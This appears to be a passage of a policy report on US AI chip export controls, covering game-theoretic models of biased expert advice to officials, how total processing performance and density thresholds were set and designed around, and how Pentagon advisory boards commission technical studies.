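| What the official does | Expected squared error, b = 0.05 | Expected squared error, b = 0.3 |
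|---|---|---|
| Ignores the chip maker and chooses 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Listens to its advice | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| Lets it choose any limit | 0.0025 | 0.090 |
| Lets it choose up to a ceiling of 1 − b | 0.0023 | 0.054 |

Dessein also found cases in which the decision-maker should delegate to an intermediary. Suppose that b = 0.3 and the official appoints an intermediary with a bias of 0.15. The chip maker's bias then differs from the intermediary's by only 0.15, so it can credibly send two messages, and the official's expected error falls to about 0.066. An assessment office with some sympathy for the industry might therefore learn things from companies that a hostile one would not, although its conclusions would also be biased in their favor.

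Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A chip maker that expects a veto has to work out what the official will accept, which brings back the strategic reporting that delegation was meant to avoid. But full delegation is hard to apply to export controls, because ministers answer for national security and will not give up the last word. More limited delegation is realistic. For example, a law that accepts a company's own attestation that its chips are secure lets the company judge what counts as secure, within limits the law sets.

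Dessein's result also depends on the official knowing how biased the adviser is. Officials who cannot see Nvidia's order book do not know how much blocking a sale to China would cost the company. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that when the conflict of interest depends on facts that only the adviser knows, advice may become more informative, and either listening to the adviser or delegating the decision to them can be better.

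Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested advice from an interested expert in a laboratory. A worker knew which of four situations applied, and a manager could either choose one of three projects after hearing from the worker or let the worker choose. In three of the situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid 120 to the manager and 10 to the worker, the worker's favourite paid the reverse, and a compromise paid 80 to each. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted the facts when they conflicted. Their messages were more informative than simpler theories predicted, and managers often kept the decision and relied on the advice. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest number of managers who took messages at face value may have helped, because they gave even calculating workers a reason to keep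 their messages meaningful. But a chip rule has higher stakes than any laboratory can offer, so companies may be less honest than these workers.

Experts can also choose what to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who can investigate what is best for himself, what is best for the decision-maker, or some mixture. He learns what suits him if he will make the decision, but if he has to persuade someone else, he knows that the listener will discount self-serving information. In some settings he therefore gathers facts that are equally useful to both, and asking for his advice works better than letting him decide. A chip maker faces a similar choice when it decides how much to spend on tracing resold chips. If it wrote its own export rules, it would have less reason to find out where those chips go.

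### Advisers with opposed interests

Officials can also ask a second expert. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) describes two advisers who speak in turn and hear each other. Both know the relevant facts exactly, and everyone knows both advisers' biases. If both want a higher limit than the official does, the official learns nothing extra from the more biased one. In this model, if Nvidia and AMD both want a looser limit, the official should listen only to the company with less to gain from it.

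Consulting two advisers who lean in opposite directions helps, even when neither would reveal anything alone. It doesn't help if both are extremists, with biases so large that the official learns nothing from either. Nor does it help to consult an extremist last. Even two moderate advisers who lean in opposite directions never reveal everything if each speaks only once, but the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), found that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out everything they know.

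Whether advisers tell the truth can depend on how the official responds when they disagree. Sobel describes a variant in which two advisers report at the same time, and both can be honest only if neither would gain by lying. Suppose a chip maker with a bias of 0.05 reports 0.50 and a security expert with a bias of −0.05 reports 0.45. The official knows that one of them is lying but not which. Splitting the difference at 0.475 would reward the liar. To deter both, the official has to threaten a limit that neither would want, such as 0.30. If the biases are 0.3 and −0.3, no threat can deter both, because any limit between 0 and 1 would reward either the chip maker or the security expert for lying.

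Real officials are unlikely to respond to a disagreement by setting a limit that nobody recommended, and splitting the difference is a natural political compromise. The models also assume that both advisers know the truth, but the think tanks that argued with Nvidia about location verification had to infer what its chips could do from published documents. A more useful opponent would have technical knowledge and a reason to want tighter limits. American AI developers could fill this role, since they run thousands of these chips together and compete with Chinese buyers for a limited supply. So could a weapons-laboratory engineer on a committee with chip makers, if he had access to the same data.

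### Claims that officials can check

In a different branch of the theory, the adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom started it independently in 1981, and Sobel explains their result. Suppose the highest safe limit is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the chip maker has a document that proves which. It always wants the official to believe the limit is higher. If the official took silence to mean the average, 0.5, a chip maker with proof of 0.7 or 0.9 would disclose it. Silence would then mean the limit was 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, an average of 0.3, so a chip maker with proof of 0.5 would disclose it too. That would lower the average for silence to 0.2, and a chip maker with proof of 0.3 would also disclose it. In the end only a chip maker with the worst evidence stays silent, so the official can infer from silence that the limit is 0.1.

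This conclusion holds even when the conflict of interest is large, which makes it attractive for chips. But it requires the official to know that the proof exists. A chip maker can choose not to measure how many of its chips go missing, and then honestly say that it has no figures. It may also have an innocent reason to stay silent, because the proof could expose trade secrets.

Another problem is that some facts can be proved in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show that she plays at least a certain level of music, but she cannot prove that she plays no better, because she might be holding back. A chip maker that wants its product to fall below a legal limit has a reason to hold back too. Its own demonstration shows only that the chip is at least as fast as it was in the demonstration, so officials learn more from a laboratory test that someone else designs.

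Independent checks can also benefit the chip maker. When b = 0.3, its advice is worthless, so the official always chooses 0.5 and the chip maker's expected loss is 0.173. If the official could see the true value, that loss would fall to 0.09. A company should therefore favour independent testing before it knows what the tests will show, but it may oppose testing once it expects a bad result, which is a good reason to agree on testing rules before a product exists.

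Companies could falsify much of what they tell officials, but only at some risk. American export law punishes false statements to BIS, so inventing a figure in a licence application is risky, whereas it is almost impossible to prosecute a company for a gloomy forecast about whether a safeguard will work. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies advice from experts who can lie, but at a cost. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof summarise its result as showing that a cost of lying can make advice more informative and may make it more attractive relative to delegation. Officials can therefore ask for specific written statements, which a company will hesitate to falsify.

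### Reputation and repeated dealings

Chip makers deal with BIS year after year, so a company that lies today may find that nobody believes it tomorrow. Suppose a lie would earn G once, being believed is worth V in every later year, and the company values a dollar next year at a fraction d of a dollar now. If one discovered lie destroys its credibility for good, honesty pays as long as

G < dV/(1 − d)

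If V is $100 million and d is 0.9, the company's credibility is worth $900 million. It will then tell the truth if lying would gain it $50 million, but lie if doing so would gain it $2 billion.

Most chip licence applications are routine, but a rule on a whole class of chips can affect billions of dollars in sales. *Cheap Talk Reputation and Coordination of Differentiated Experts*, which models customers who consult specialists such as mechanics and doctors, found that fully honest advice may break down when some problems are much more profitable than others. An adviser's long record of accurate answers to small questions is therefore weak evidence that its answer to a large one will be honest. In the same model, honesty also declines as experts become more numerous and more specialised, which is a reason not to divide chip questions among many specialists.

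For reputation to keep an expert honest, someone must also find out the truth and remember who said what. Officials may never learn that a limit was too high, because foreign weapons programmes keep their purchases secret. Technical staff in Washington also change jobs often, so the official who was misled may have left by the time the evidence arrives.

A concern for reputation can also make advice worse. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, argue that even good experts are reluctant to admit ignorance, because a bad expert would have to say the same thing. Checking whether anyone could have answered the question does more to solve this than checking whether the expert's predictions come true. For example, an official who wants to know how soon Huawei will match the H200 could first ask outside engineers whether the evidence can support any date. Advisers who hear one another can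 also go along with earlier speakers. Krishna and Morgan describe earlier work in which experts who care only about appearing correct neglect their own information when they speak in turn.

### Where chips do not fit the models

In the models, one adviser knows the answer, but no chip maker knows the highest safe limit, which depends partly on foreign militaries' needs and on how much risk the government will accept. Officials would do better to ask a company what a chip can do than where the limit should be, because the company knows what the chip can do and its answer is easier to check.

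The squared loss is also a poor fit because it treats a limit that is too high as no worse than one that is too low by the same amount. A limit that is too low loses sales, but BIS can raise it later, whereas one that is too high may put chips into a weapons laboratory, and nobody can recall them. An official who is more afraid of setting the limit too high will choose one below the midpoint of each band. That choice is further from what the chip maker wants, so the chip maker can send fewer credible messages.

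Officials can benefit from having more than one question to ask. Sobel describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which an adviser can credibly rank several unknown quantities even though its claims about the size of any one of them would be worthless. This works when the quantities are independent and look similar enough to the official that the adviser has no reason to favour one. BIS might learn more by asking Nvidia which of three kinds of location check would cost least than by asking how much one would cost.

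### Officials with aims of their own

The discussion so far has assumed that the official wants the right answer. Dessein and Holden (2021) consider people who enjoy decision-making for its own sake. Such superiors may refuse to delegate even when their subordinates know more, and the problem is worst at the top of the hierarchy. Kessler reportedly insisted on a veto over nearly every licence, which would fit this pattern, but an official who distrusted the licensing process might do the same.

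Layers of officials can sometimes improve the information that reaches the top. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one. If the two officials have opposite biases, the senior's filtering of the reports makes it safer for the junior to be truthful. For some levels of disagreement, the minister then does better by listening than by delegating, which reverses Dessein's result. A Commerce official sympathetic to exporters might report more candidly through a sceptical superior, although the model depends on the minister knowing both biases.

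Officials may also come to serve the industry they regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, since governments can protect companies from competitors and companies can offer politicians votes and money. His evidence included American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

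More recent evidence is mixed. Jason and Susan Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), examined about 30 federal rules and nearly 1,700 public comments, and found that business commenters influenced the final rules but other commenters did not. That could be capture, or the companies could have supplied better information, which is the reason for consulting them. The prospect of a job in industry does not always make officials lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and their results mostly supported the opposite theory, that lawyers enforce the law more aggressively to show future employers their skill.

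Critics of the theory also point out that Congress removed federal control of air fares and routes in 1978 although most large airlines had opposed this, which is hard to explain if regulated companies control their regulators. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argued that scholars diagnose capture too readily. They require evidence that policy shifted from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry intended and helped to cause the shift.

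American chip policy does not clearly meet that standard for capture. BIS imposed the 2022 and 2023 controls despite the cost to chip makers, which counts against simple capture. The H200 approvals, which Nvidia and AMD had lobbied for, are a more plausible case, but without knowing the government's reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether the lobbying changed the decision.

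## How a chip's performance is turned into a legal threshold

Officials have to turn the advice they receive into a number. An exporter must be able to work out from a chip's specifications whether the chip needs a licence, and a customs officer has to reach the same answer. The number should rise with the chip's usefulness for the purposes officials fear, and the rule should not cover ordinary electronics. It also has to be hard for engineers to avoid by redesigning the chip. American officials faced this problem with supercomputers in the 1990s. For AI chips, BIS has set or changed its limits in four main rules since October 2022, and Nvidia responded to the first two with new chips that fell just outside the limits.

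### Total processing performance

The main legal measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chip makers count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip contains several processors, the exporter adds up their scores. If it can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

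Nvidia's specifications for the A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, list 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. On 8-bit numbers the chip performs 624 trillion operations a second, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. A chip therefore doesn't get a higher TPP merely by doing more calculations on shorter numbers.

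The H100's specifications are easier to misread because the headline figure for 8-bit arithmetic, 3,958 trillion operations a second, assumes that half the numbers are zeros arranged in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. The legal measure excludes this shortcut. Without it, the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832.

The first version of the measure, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), was much less clear. Companies complained that it did not define an "operation" and that the industry had no agreed definition either. It also based the bit length on a calculation's longest input or output. The A100 adds up its 8-bit multiplications as 32-bit numbers, so on a literal reading its score would have quadrupled, although BIS's worked example counted 8-bit arithmetic at 8 bits. BIS took a year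 to correct this drafting error. The agency and its industry committee considered writing a manual, then decided to simplify the formula and base the bit length on inputs alone.

BIS still relies on the seller for the figures. The exporter must use the theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. That makes the score easy to check and hard to understate, since a company that wanted a lower legal score would have to advertise a slower chip. But the maximum does not account for how fast data reaches the processor, so a chip can perform below its score when its processor sits idle waiting for data.

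### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid by selling smaller chips. Suppose a designer cut the A100 into three equal parts, each with a TPP of 1,664. All three would fall far below a limit of 4,800, yet a buyer could link them together and have most of an A100 again. BIS's answer was to divide by the area of silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

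The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 6.04. If it were split into three equal chips, each would have a third of the performance and a third of the area, so the density of each would still be 6.04. To lower the density, a designer has to use more silicon for the same amount of computing, which makes the computing more expensive.

The area includes only processing silicon with the three-dimensional transistors used in modern chips, so a designer cannot lower a chip's performance per unit of area by attaching cheap, older silicon. Disabled circuits on a modern chip do count towards the area, however. This kept the figure low for Nvidia's H20, which uses the same silicon as the H100 with much of the arithmetic capacity disabled.

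The speeds in this table come from Nvidia's published specifications, and the TPP and density are calculated with the formulas. Link speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips, and memory speed is how fast it reads its own memory. Both are in gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Link speed | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 | 2,039 |
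| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

### October 2022: computing power and link speed

BIS officials told GAO that they began work on the first rule in spring 2022. They took technical advice from the Energy Department and spoke to companies. Under the rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it both scored 4,800 or more on the early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connections to working memory did not count towards the data rate.

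BIS almost certainly drew these limits around the A100, which scored 4 per cent above the first limit and had a link speed of exactly 600. Requiring both made sense because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, so fast arithmetic should be less useful if the links are slow. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, had a TPP of about 5,300 but was not restricted because it had no fast links. BIS wrote that it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade, so the link test looks like a deliberate compromise.

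The rule's weakness was that it covered only chips that met both conditions. If a chip's links ran slower than 600 gigabytes a second, the rule set no limit on its computing power. Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia was producing the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second and its computing power unchanged. In 2023 it slowed the H100's links in the same way to make the H800, which had more than three times the computing power named in the rule and needed no licence.

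Slower links add little to training time. If a training run spends a fifth of its time moving data between chips, cutting the link speed from 600 to 400 makes that part take 50 per cent longer and the whole run 10 per cent longer. Engineers can reduce the delay by having the chips calculate while they wait for data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report.

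Reuters reported on the A800 in November 2022, so officials could have learned of it without secret intelligence. A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had learned from press reports, public comments and the intelligence agencies that further chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. This suggests that officials had not knowingly accepted the gap in 2022. They meant to spare gaming cards, but they seem to have misjudged how much a training chip needs links that carry 600 gigabytes a second rather than 400, which the engineers who designed those links could have told them.

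The corrected rule appeared on 17 October 2023 and was due to take effect a month later. Nvidia told investors that the government had applied it to the company's main data-centre chips on 23 October. Nvidia therefore had nearly a year to sell the A800 in China.

### October 2023: performance density

The second rule dropped the link limit, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explained on the day the rule came out. In its published reply to a commenter, BIS incorrectly said it was keeping the link measure, but the new legal text has no such limit.

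BIS replaced the link test with two tiers. The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and smaller ones with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, slightly below the A100's. Data-centre chips in this tier need a licence, at the time under a presumption of denial for China. A lower tier covers data-centre chips in either of two ranges:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
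- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Exporters of lower-tier chips could avoid a full licence application by notifying BIS, which then had 25 days to consult the other agencies and object. Companies had used this procedure 66 times by the time of GAO's December 2024 report.

The A800 and H800 now needed licences whatever the speed of their links. The RTX 4090 also needed one unless BIS accepted a notification, because without the link test little in the rule separated a gaming card with a TPP above 4,800 from a training chip. BIS exempted less powerful chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower gaming card for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scored just under 4,800.

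BIS meant this rule mainly to stop buyers from combining many smaller data-centre chips into something equally powerful. It gave this as the purpose of the density test, and it described the chips of concern as useful for training AI. Neither tier has a test of memory speed.

### The H20 and the missing measure

The H20 falls just below the new limits. Its TPP is 2,368, and the first range of the lower tier begins at 2,400. Its performance density is 2.91, below the 3.2 needed to put it in the second range. Matching the arithmetic throughput of one H100 takes almost seven H20s, so the rule made training in China considerably more expensive, as BIS intended.

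A chip does different work when it runs a finished language model, because it has to read the whole model from memory to write each word or piece of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, takes up 70 gigabytes if each is stored in one byte. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read this model in 17.5 milliseconds and write about 57 words or pieces of words a second for a single user. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second and can write about 48. The H20 is therefore 19 per cent faster at this task, although it has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic capacity.

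The H20's lead over the H100 disappears when many people use the chip at once, because one reading of the model can serve all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Each word takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations, so the H20 can write at most about 2,100 words a second in total. The H100 overtakes it at roughly 44 simultaneous users. The H100 is also much quicker at reading a long question, which depends mostly on arithmetic. These figures are idealised because they ignore the memory each conversation takes up, but they show how a chip can be weak on the legal measure and strong at an important job.

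The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis pointed this out in November 2023, within weeks of the rule, and put the H20's advantage at more than 20 per cent. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, controls on AI hardware concentrated on processors until December 2024, when BIS added the fast memory that AI chips use. But that change covered only memory sold separately, so Nvidia could still sell the H20, which comes with its memory attached. In April 2025, 17 months after SemiAnalysis's article, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required licences for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. By July 2025, the government had told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

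Officials had some excuse for the original omission. They set out to limit training, and running models became more important from late 2024, when developers began selling models that write out long reasoning before answering. The delay is harder to excuse as a technical error. By the end of 2023, officials could read in the trade press what they had failed to measure. BIS can also stop a single product without a new rule by writing to the company to require a licence, as it did for the A100 in August 2022 and the H20 in 2025. For most of those 17 months, officials had either decided to tolerate the H20 or failed to agree on what to do about it.

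### Designing to a published limit

Nvidia does not regard the A800 or the H20 as evasion. In November 2022 it told Reuters that the A800 met the government's clear test and that customers could not program it to exceed the limit. The second point mattered because the rule also covered chips that buyers could reprogram to run faster. On this view, a company that sells chips with links of 400 gigabytes a second has complied with a rule that permits up to 600.

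The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has come close to accepting that it is unfair to blame companies for doing no more than the rules require. One commenter on the 2022 rule argued that companies' own compliance programmes made further controls less necessary. BIS replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written", so the government still had to write rules that dealt with its concerns.

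In December 2023, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit so that it could still do AI, she would control it the very next day. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) had already described a "gray zone" of chips that stay below the density limit but defeat the purpose of the rule, and that might face notification and later restrictions. A company that designs its chips years ahead cannot easily plan for that risk. If the real limit depends on what officials will think of the finished product, companies with good access to those officials have an advantage.

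The companies have the stronger legal argument. But a chip maker designing to a limit also uses its knowledge of its customers to decide which feature they will miss least. Nvidia reduced link speed but kept arithmetic speed in the A800, then reduced arithmetic speed and raised memory speed in the H20. Officials could learn something from each choice about what Chinese buyers valued, and this evidence was more believable than advice because Nvidia stood to lose sales if it chose badly. Officials could have learned the same thing before publishing a limit by asking engineers how they would design a chip to fit under it.

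### January 2026: ceilings for the H200

The January 2026 rule, which opened case-by-case review to some chips for China, uses ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory speed. The H200 is well below both, at 15,832 and 4,800. BIS also names AMD's MI325X as an example. It only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 according to AMD's specifications. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds both ceilings.

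A general limit on processors now included memory speed, more than two years after SemiAnalysis's warning. BIS requires traffic between the processor and any memory chip to count towards either the memory figure or the link figure, wherever the memory sits. A designer therefore cannot lower both figures by moving the memory, but link speed has no ceiling.

BIS also made it harder to design a chip to fall just within the limit. According to its summary of the rule, the new policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The rule caps the volume of each product sold to China at half of its American sales, so a chip made only for China, as the A800 and H20 were, would have an allowance of zero. However, because the cap applies to each product separately, a company with two qualifying chips gets two allowances, and the rule does not limit the total computing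 power that China may buy.

The H200's specifications were public, so nobody had to discover what it could do. President Trump had already announced that sales could go ahead, and the ceilings are high enough to allow both the H200 and its nearest American rival. Anyone who thinks the 21,000 ceiling is too high disagrees with the government about how much computing power China should have, and better measurement would not settle that disagreement.

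### November 2026: computing power by remote access

All these limits describe one chip, so they did not stop Chinese companies from renting thousands at once in other countries. The November 2026 rule on remote access counts the total instead. A data centre may provide such a company with up to 12 million TPP before its suppliers need a licence, according to the National Law Review (2026), and sites that share computing work count together. In H100s, the limit is

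12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

or about 760 chips. TechCrunch put it at about 750, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported, which is what one gets by rounding the H100's score up to 16,000.

A cluster of that size is useful but far from the largest. It could in theory perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A customer just under the limit would need more than two years to perform that many operations.

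The earlier rules limited combined computing power only for supercomputers. That limit applies to systems that can perform 100,000 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or twice as many on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. Numbers this long are suited to simulating weapons, but AI developers mostly use shorter ones. Reaching the 64-bit figure would take about 1,500 H100s, roughly twice as many as the new limit allows, all within that space.

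The total ignores memory speed, an omission that also helped the H20, though the effect here is milder. It counts 758 H200s the same as 758 H100s, although the H200s read their memory 43 per cent faster. It also measures computing power at any moment, not how long a customer rents it. And since only linked sites count together, a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without reaching the limit at any of them. An older BIS rule may limit this tactic. It requires a licence for chips supplied "for" a Chinese company, and Holland & Knight report that BIS reads this to include any data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing power.

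Officials had known about renting since at least October 2023, when BIS wrote that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres abroad and asked cloud providers to suggest rules. The limit came 37 months later. Meanwhile, demand for AI chips grew in the countries around China, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

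The delay had more to do with law and politics than with measurement. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because that was a service, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers. It now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered some of this renting. If so, BIS left the rule largely unenforced for three years and told the industry nearly the opposite. The White House's National Security Council and the Treasury, rather than BIS, wrote the new rule.

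The rule also excludes from the 12 million any computing power that a company uses only to recommend products, videos or other content to its customers, provided that someone files a report with BIS. China's large internet companies depend on such systems, and ranking videos poses no obvious threat to American security. But the same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night with the same TPP. BIS can check a cluster's size from its specifications, but to find out what the cluster is doing, it has to start with what the company reports.

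## Defense Science Board task forces and commissioned studies

The Pentagon has taken difficult technical questions to outside scientists and engineers since it created the Defense Science Board (DSB) in 1956. For each question, the board usually sets up a task force of perhaps a dozen experts, who hear secret briefings, talk to companies and write a report. A 1976 DSB task force on technology exports led to a change in American law. In the 1990s, two government departments commissioned a university study of supercomputers that led directly to new export limits. In 2026 the Pentagon merged the DSB into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB), which works in much the same way.

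### From a written task to a report

The Department of War's *Charter* (2026) lets only three officials assign tasks to the new board: the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. (The Trump administration has called the Defense Department the Department of War since September 2025.) The Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules, would have to persuade one of them to ask its question, unless Congress ordered the study by law.

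The sponsor sets out the questions in a document called the terms of reference. Their wording largely determines which facts the task force collects and which experts it needs. If the sponsor asks whether the American armed forces can get enough chips, the members will study factories and suppliers. They would need quite different evidence to say what a Chinese laboratory could do with an H200.

The board's staff and senior officials then suggest members, according to the Department of War's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026), and the federal official who manages the board narrows the list. The Under Secretary reviews the list with the department's White House liaison, lawyers check that it complies with the charter, and the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary makes the appointments. New members complete their financial disclosures and ethics training only after they are appointed. Task force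 members who don't sit on the main board go through the same process.

Members receive travel costs but no pay. They become temporary government employees and have to use their own judgement, whereas most industry members of Commerce's standing committees represent their companies. As government employees, they are subject to the criminal law on conflicts of interest, which bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. An exemption allows members of advisory committees to work on general policy that affects their employer, provided it affects the employer only as one of a class of companies.

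An Intel engineer can therefore usually advise on the supply of chips to the armed forces. An Nvidia engineer would find it much harder to qualify for a study of AI chip exports, because Nvidia sells most of those chips. The exemption also does not cover company shares, which many chip engineers own. Unless the Pentagon grants a waiver, the people who know most about the leading chips could brief such a task force but not join it.

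A task force reports its findings to the full board and cannot give them directly to the department. The board debates the findings, in public unless a legal exception applies, and then sends its advice up through the Under Secretary. Under the charter, the department "may act upon" the advice, and officials do not have to explain why they have rejected any of it.

The Defense Science Board task force report *Balancing Openness and Security Across the DoD Academic Research Enterprise* (2023) sorted its recommendations by who could carry them out, which made them easier to follow up. It separated steps the Under Secretary could take alone from those that needed other parts of the Pentagon and those on which the Under Secretary could only lobby other organisations. Most advice about chip exports would belong in the last group. The study took ten months from the signing of its terms to the final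 report, quick enough to be useful for chips that take two or three years to design.

### Two task forces on chips

The Defense Science Board's chip study, *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority* (2022), took much longer. It lists briefings from February to November 2020, but the board did not issue the final report until October 2022. Between the first briefings and the final report, Nvidia released the A100 and announced its successor, the H100. BIS published its first AI chip rule in the same month as the report.

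The sponsor had asked seven questions, mostly about how the armed forces could get trustworthy chips, including obsolete parts for old weapons and parts that withstand radiation. Eight of the eleven people who completed the study worked for companies, including IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Eight government advisers from bodies such as the National Security Agency and the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory assisted the task force. It heard repeatedly from the intelligence agencies, and also from the Commerce Department and the Semiconductor Industry Association. No one from Nvidia or AMD is listed as a member or briefer.

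A panel like this has access to most kinds of evidence an export study would need, although it would have to add the makers of the chips under review. But Intel gave four of the briefings and had an employee on the task force. An IBM scientist co-chaired it, and IBM supplied most of one session. Companies that might win government money to build chips in America had an interest in what the panel recommended. Outsiders cannot tell whether this affected its conclusions, because the findings and recommendations are secret.

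A second study, the Defense Science Board's *Secure Electronic Processing* (2023), was more relevant to the dispute over location verification. The same IBM scientist, Robert Wisnieff, chaired its task force, which examined commercial processors with built-in security, their weaknesses, the alternatives to buying them, and whether they could protect military technology from theft or tampering. A chip that reports its location also has to protect a secret key from its owner, so the engineers who studied these processors could probably have told Congress how hard it would be to extract such a key. However, their study concerned the Pentagon's own equipment, and the published summary includes their questions but none of their recommendations.

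The summary also shows how small the circle of reviewers can be. Eric Evans, who chaired the board, was one of the task force's five ordinary members, and he then signed the letter endorsing its recommendations. Another member, John Manferdelli, had co-chaired the 2022 study. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few experts have the right knowledge and security clearances, but a board provides little outside check when it reviews its own chairman's work.

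### JASON and the National Academies

JASON, a group of a few dozen scientists, has advised the American government since 1960. Most members are university professors, and many have security clearances. They do most of their work over several weeks each summer, on questions that agencies propose and JASON can decline. The members choose who joins, but the group depends on government agencies for funding. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked JASON to admit three people it had picked. JASON refused and DARPA stopped funding it, although another Pentagon office soon took over the funding. When the Pentagon ended its main contract with JASON in 2019, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency kept the group going.

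The National Academies are private, non-profit bodies that Congress chartered to advise the government. They negotiate a written statement of task with a study's sponsor, then choose the committee themselves and let the public comment on the proposed members. Outside experts review the draft report, and the sponsor cannot change it. Committees can use classified material when they need it, but the Academies usually publish at least part of their results.

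| Body | Who sets the question | Who chooses the members |
|---|---|---|
| DSB, now STIB | Pentagon leaders, or Congress by law | Pentagon leaders |
| JASON | An agency, if JASON accepts | JASON's members |
| National Academies | The sponsor and the Academies together | The Academies, after public comment |

The National Academies also studied the Pentagon's chip supply in *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). The committee's task included assessing how other countries support their chip industries and how America could lead at each stage of production. Like the DSB in 2022, the committee was mainly looking for ways to secure chips for America.

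### The Bucy report of 1976

The DSB studied export controls half a century ago. Pentagon officials worried that companies were transferring advanced technology to the Soviet Union as trade with the communist countries grew. The Pentagon's director of research and its office for international security affairs sponsored a task force under J. Fred Bucy, executive vice president of the chip maker Texas Instruments. Six members came from companies, including two from Texas Instruments, and eight came from government, including officials from the CIA and the Commerce Department.

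Bucy divided the technical work among four panels, which covered airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and solid-state devices (which include chips). Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, sat on the solid-state panel with managers from Fairchild, Motorola and other firms. The head of DARPA sat on that panel and the main task force. The panels compared American industry with its foreign rivals, judged what communist countries could already make, and then examined how those countries might acquire what they couldn't.

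According to the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), all four concluded that the government should worry most about design and manufacturing know-how, which the task force defined as the detailed knowledge of how to make things. A country that buys a jet engine has one engine, but a country whose engineers learn from an American company how to design and build engines can make as many as it wants and improve them, and nobody can take the knowledge back.

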